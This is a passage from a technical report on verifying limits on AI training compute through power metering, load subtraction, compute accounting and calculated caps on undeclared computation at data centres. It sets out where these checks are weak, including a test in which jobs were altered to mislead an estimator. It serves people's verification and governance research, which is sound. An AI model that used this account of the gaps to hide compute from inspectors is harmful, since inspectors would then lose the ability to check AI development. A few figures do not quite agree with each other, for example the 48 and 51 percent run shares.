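If no meter isolates the run, an inspector can still subtract the other loads from the site's total and treat the remainder as the run's energy use. The figures for those loads may come from submeters, an operator's allocation rule or only a list of declared jobs. The remainder can be a good estimate if the run dominates the site's load, but it can be nearly useless if the run is small.

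### How errors grow

Let M be the IT energy behind the meter and O the energy of all the other loads. The run's energy is then M − O. If the run's true share of M is q, the other loads make up 1 − q. A relative error e in O shifts the remainder by e × (1 − q) × M, and dividing that by the run's energy, q × M, gives the relative error in the run:

error in the run = e × (1 − q) ÷ q

The table shows the result when the inspector's figure for the other loads is off by 10 percent.

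| Run's share of IT energy | Error in the run's energy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 190% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 48% (the 40-megawatt example run) | 11% |
| 80% | 2.5% |

If a run uses 5 percent of the energy in the 100-megawatt example facility, roughly the share needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the error is nearly twice the run's energy, so subtraction cannot show whether the run took place. At 51 percent, the share that corresponds to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the error is just under 10 percent of the run's energy.

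If the figure for the other loads is off by 10 percent, the run must use at least a quarter of the IT energy for the subtraction to stay within the 30 percent margin that the EU allows developers.

Subtraction also multiplies any percentage error in the total by 1/q. Suppose the facility's PUE is 1.2 but the inspector uses 1.25. The estimated IT energy falls 4 percent, from 180 to 172.8 GWh. After subtracting 93.6 GWh for the other loads, the inspector gets 79.2 GWh for the run instead of 86.4, which is 8 percent too low.

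The remaining uncertainty also depends on whether the errors in the estimates of the other loads are independent. If ten equal loads are each estimated with an independent error of about 10 percent, the error in their sum is typically about 3 percent. If a shared assumption, such as an idle power that is too low, makes all ten estimates about 10 percent too low, the sum is also about 10 percent too low.

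The inspector can get an upper limit on the run's energy by subtracting the least energy that the other loads could have used, and a lower limit by subtracting the most. If the other loads are 43 megawatts, known to within 10 percent, the example run's compute lies between 8.3×10^25 and 1.03×10^26 FLOP. The lower figure holds only if the list of other loads is complete, because the energy of any unlisted load is counted as the run's.

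Moving the meter closer to the chips leaves less to subtract. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, but the inspector has to estimate the energy of cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors. Measuring the AI chips alone avoids those estimates but could mean altering the servers to fit a sensor between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

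### Accounting for operations

An inspector can also compare computation instead of energy, checking the work an operator declares against the work it could have done. This is called compute accounting, and the operator has to show that its checked declarations leave too little capacity for a prohibited run.

At a large site, the load left after subtraction must be very small to rule out an undeclared training run. The example facility has about 86,000 H100s, which provide 186 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.7 percent of the total. The operator would have to account for more than 96 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a run of that size. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, 63 percent would be enough.

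*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of why declared and actual computation can differ. An operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5×10^25 because they recomputed values to save memory. Training software needs the intermediate results of each calculation again when it works out how to change the weights. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software often discards some and calculates them a second time.

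Both numbers in the example can be correct. The lower one counts the operations that the training method requires (model operations), and the higher one counts the operations that the chips executed (hardware operations). Because the EU's count excludes recomputation, the legal total would be 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who compared it with the hardware total would find 5×10^24 FLOP unexplained, which is half the EU's threshold, even though the developer had declared everything the rules require.

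Recomputation adds at most about a third to the operations in an ordinary run, so it probably doesn't account for the whole 50 percent gap. If the inspector allowed for the full third, the declared run would account for 1.33×10^25 FLOP, and 1.7×10^24 would remain unexplained. But if the software had recomputed nothing, that allowance would include 3.3×10^24 operations that never took place.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting, each with a different treatment of this problem:

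| Method | Total to explain | What a declared job explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours that the chips were active | Declared model operations ÷ the most a chip could plausibly perform per hour |
| Estimate operations from power | Hardware operations implied by the power readings | Declared model operations × an allowance for recomputation |
| Match the power pattern | Hours that the chips were active | Hours in which the measured pattern fits the declared job |

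A cautious inspector would assume a high speed in the first method and a low allowance in the second, but this can leave an honest operator unable to account for all its chip use. Suppose the inspector assumes that a declared run of 10^25 FLOP reached 50 percent of peak speed, which accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's software reached only 40 percent, the run used 6.9 million, and a fifth of its chip-hours would look undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, or that an agreement could limit how much recomputation operators may do. Banning recomputation completely would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so the second method suits it better.

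Some evidence does not depend on counting operations. If the network links between groups of chips are too slow for joint training, those chips could not have taken part in one large run, however efficiently they worked. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits promising, and give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. They also warn that better distributed training methods could make these limits ineffective. Google's experiments with training over ordinary internet links suggest this is a serious concern.

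### Why an operation has no fixed energy

The second method in the table and any other subtraction based on declared jobs instead of submeters require converting between operations and energy. A single efficiency figure such as 3×10^11 FLOP per joule does not show how much this conversion can vary.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by the three researchers who simulated the facility-level training detector, models a chip's power as:

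P = r × F + P0

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P0 is the power the chip draws regardless of its work. A meter records only the total power, P. The same reading could come from many operations that each use little energy or from fewer operations that each use more.

To find out how much r varies, the team ran matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI models, on an NVIDIA A100. The dimensions of the matrices fix the number of operations exactly, so dividing the measured energy by that number gives the energy per operation. The team tested 60 combinations of number format, data values and location of the data in memory:

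| Factor | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Location of the data in memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

For 16-bit work alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). At those rates, the chips would use between 3.1 and 6.1 GWh for 10^25 operations.

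The values in the data affect a chip's energy use because transistors use energy when they switch, and some sequences of numbers make more of them switch than others. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that the power an A100 drew for the same multiplication could vary by up to 67 percent with the values in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the chip was also about 4 percent slower in the high-power case, so the energy per operation rose by about 74 percent. The same paper cites tests by Gregersen and colleagues in which power changed by nearly 40 percent while the running time stayed the same, so a record of running time would not have shown the difference.

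Location had little effect in the A100 tests because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. It matters much more when a model generates text. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), an energy model for H100-class chips, assumes 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit operation in the arithmetic units and 11.68 picojoules for each bit read from main memory. Reading one 16-bit weight would use as much energy as about 360 operations. The arithmetic figure excludes much of what the A100 measurements include, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, an inspector should not apply A100 figures to newer chips.

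Idle power is uncertain too. The A100 drew 62.9 watts before any program had loaded and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Its draw then fell to 76.5 watts over five successive readings. An inspector who subtracts one fixed idle figure for each chip will be wrong in at least some of these states.

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing what ran. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) predicts the energy of calculations on NVIDIA's B200 chip with a mean error of 0.69 percent. Its model takes a count of each kind of event inside the chip, such as arithmetic operations and bytes moved along each path. It multiplies each count by the energy per event, adjusts for voltage and adds the chip's background power. Moving data took 17.9 percent of the energy in one standard multiplication. A rewritten program used about 5.5 percent less total energy for the same multiplication, mostly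 because it moved less data.

The team could count the events because it had the programs and could rerun them with the chip's counters switched on. An inspector with a meter and a declared number of operations has neither the programs nor the counts. In the 16-bit A100 tests, the energy per operation ranged from 33 percent below to 33 percent above a midpoint of 1.64 picojoules. If the inspector knew the energy of the example facility's other loads only to within 33 percent, the error in the 40-megawatt run would be 36 percent. For a run that used a fifth of the site's energy, the error would be more than 130 percent. With a submeter on the other loads, the inspector could subtract their energy directly instead of converting operations to energy.

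### A cap on undeclared compute

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses these ranges to calculate the most computation that could have run beyond the declared work. The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate, that the declared operations ran, and that the inspector has confirmed their number format. It then applies two constraints.

One is unexplained energy. The declared work could have used anything from the lowest to the highest energy per operation, and the chip's other power draw also has a range. The difference between the highest and lowest totals is energy that the inspector cannot assign with confidence. Dividing it by the least energy that an undeclared operation could use gives the most operations it could have powered. As a fraction of the chip's capacity, this is:

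energy limit = (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP0 ÷ F_max) ÷ r_min

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used, and F_max is the chip's peak speed in the declared format. The two values of r in the inner brackets are the ends of its range for declared work. ΔP0 is the width of the range for the chip's other power draw, and r_min is the least energy per undeclared operation.

The other constraint is spare machine time. Declared work that uses a share h of the capacity leaves at most 1 − h of the time for anything else:

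time limit = (1 − h) × γ

The factor γ is the chip's speed in the undeclared work's number format divided by its speed in the declared work's format. An A100 performs 8-bit operations up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ can be 2.

The cap is the smaller of the two limits. For declared 16-bit work on the A100, r_high − r_low is 1.09 picojoules, ΔP0 ÷ F_max adds 0.13, and r_min is 0.51. The limits then depend only on h:

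| Declared use of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work widens the range of energies that the inspector has to accept, but it also leaves less machine time for undeclared work. The cap on undeclared work therefore peaks where these two limits meet, at 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared 16-bit format. It can exceed 1 because the chip can perform more operations in a faster format. At this peak, metering energy adds very little to counting chips and hours. If the undeclared work also had to be in 16-bit format, the cap would peak at 0.66.

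The cap is the most undeclared work that the readings cannot rule out, and the actual amount could be zero. It is deliberately conservative because it combines the most unfavorable end of every range, and there may be no single job that can reach them all at once. Measurements on another A100 showed that the true worst-case ambiguity is at least 0.41 of capacity, so it lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

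### What the strictest checks add

Further checks and assumptions narrow the ranges. The team added them one at a time, keeping all the earlier ones in place:

| Added check or assumption | Worst-case cap |
|---|---|
| Meter reading and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Inspector repeats the declared work and measures its energy | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
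| Chip has a program and its data loaded throughout, which narrows the range for its other power draw | 0.059 |

The second row applies only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage and therefore more energy per operation. Without that knowledge, repeating the work would leave the cap at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed, the operator could lock it, or an antenna might detect it, but none of these methods is ready for inspections. The row is also based on a difference of only 0.05 picojoules per operation between the inspector's and operator's hardware. With a difference of 0.2, which the team considers possible between chips from different makers, the cap would be about 0.54.

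The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption, not a measurement of the site. The earlier rows use 0.51 picojoules per operation, a figure from artificial calculations that produced nothing useful. The team then took measurements while running part of a trained language model on real text in two configurations, and found that the extra operations used at least 2.53 picojoules each. That is a reasonable guide to useful AI work on this chip, but the team does not present it as a minimum for all useful computation.

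About 70 percent of the final 0.059 comes from the chip's other power draw. Measuring it directly during the inspection would reduce the cap to about 0.03.

Even the A100 fraction of 0.059 could be too loose for a large site. Running at peak speed for 90 days, the example facility's 86,000 H100s could perform 6.7×10^26 operations. If the same fraction applied to them, the cap would be 3.9×10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American one. The cap would meet the EU's threshold only if the site had no more than about 22,000 H100s. This scaling is only an illustration, because the paper gives no formula for many chips behind one meter.

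### Beyond one chip and a perfect meter

The ranges came from a single chip model, the A100. When the team repeated the measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed within 2 to 3 percent, so individual A100s seem to differ little. The effect of different firmware, cooling or chip generations is unknown. The team also argues that hidden training would probably use 16-bit numbers, which would justify the lower figure of 0.66. That is reasonable for an A100, but newer chips can train in 8-bit floating-point formats, so the argument may not hold for them.

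Assuming a perfect meter favors the inspector. Random noise averages out over time, but a meter that reads 1 percent low will still read 1 percent low after 90 days. The experiments also used the chip's own energy counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure, so the team allowed for a 5 percent error in the idle readings. A meter on the power supply would have its own calibration error and also record cooling and conversion losses. The error and the losses would both widen the range for other power draw and raise the cap.

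The team could not control the clock speed on the platform, so the 16-bit range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules leaves out most of the effect of voltage. Including that effect would also raise the cap. However, the method uses only the total energy, and a detailed power trace might rule out some combinations because real chips can't change their power arbitrarily.

Subtracting the declared loads assumes that the declared work really ran. This assumption needs separate evidence, perhaps from rerunning samples of that work or from a current probe like the one Kimpson tested.

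Estimates can be much more accurate when the operator cooperates and the type of work is known. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher estimated the operations in small language-model training jobs on two NVIDIA V100 chips without using the jobs' code. The estimator used the chips' power, their memory activity and the traffic between them. After calibration on two thirds of 88 training configurations, it had a median error of 10.4 percent on the rest. A version that used only power had a median error of 12.9 percent, so most of the information came from the power readings. When the researcher altered jobs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 percent.

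The cooperative jobs all used 16-bit numbers and kept the chips busy at least 80 percent of the time, which removed much of the variation in energy per operation. They also had the chips to themselves, so the estimator had no other jobs to subtract. On a shared meter, subtraction would add its own error. For the example run, an 11 percent error in the energy and a 10.4 percent error in converting it to compute would make the compute estimate about 22 percent too high if both errors raised it.
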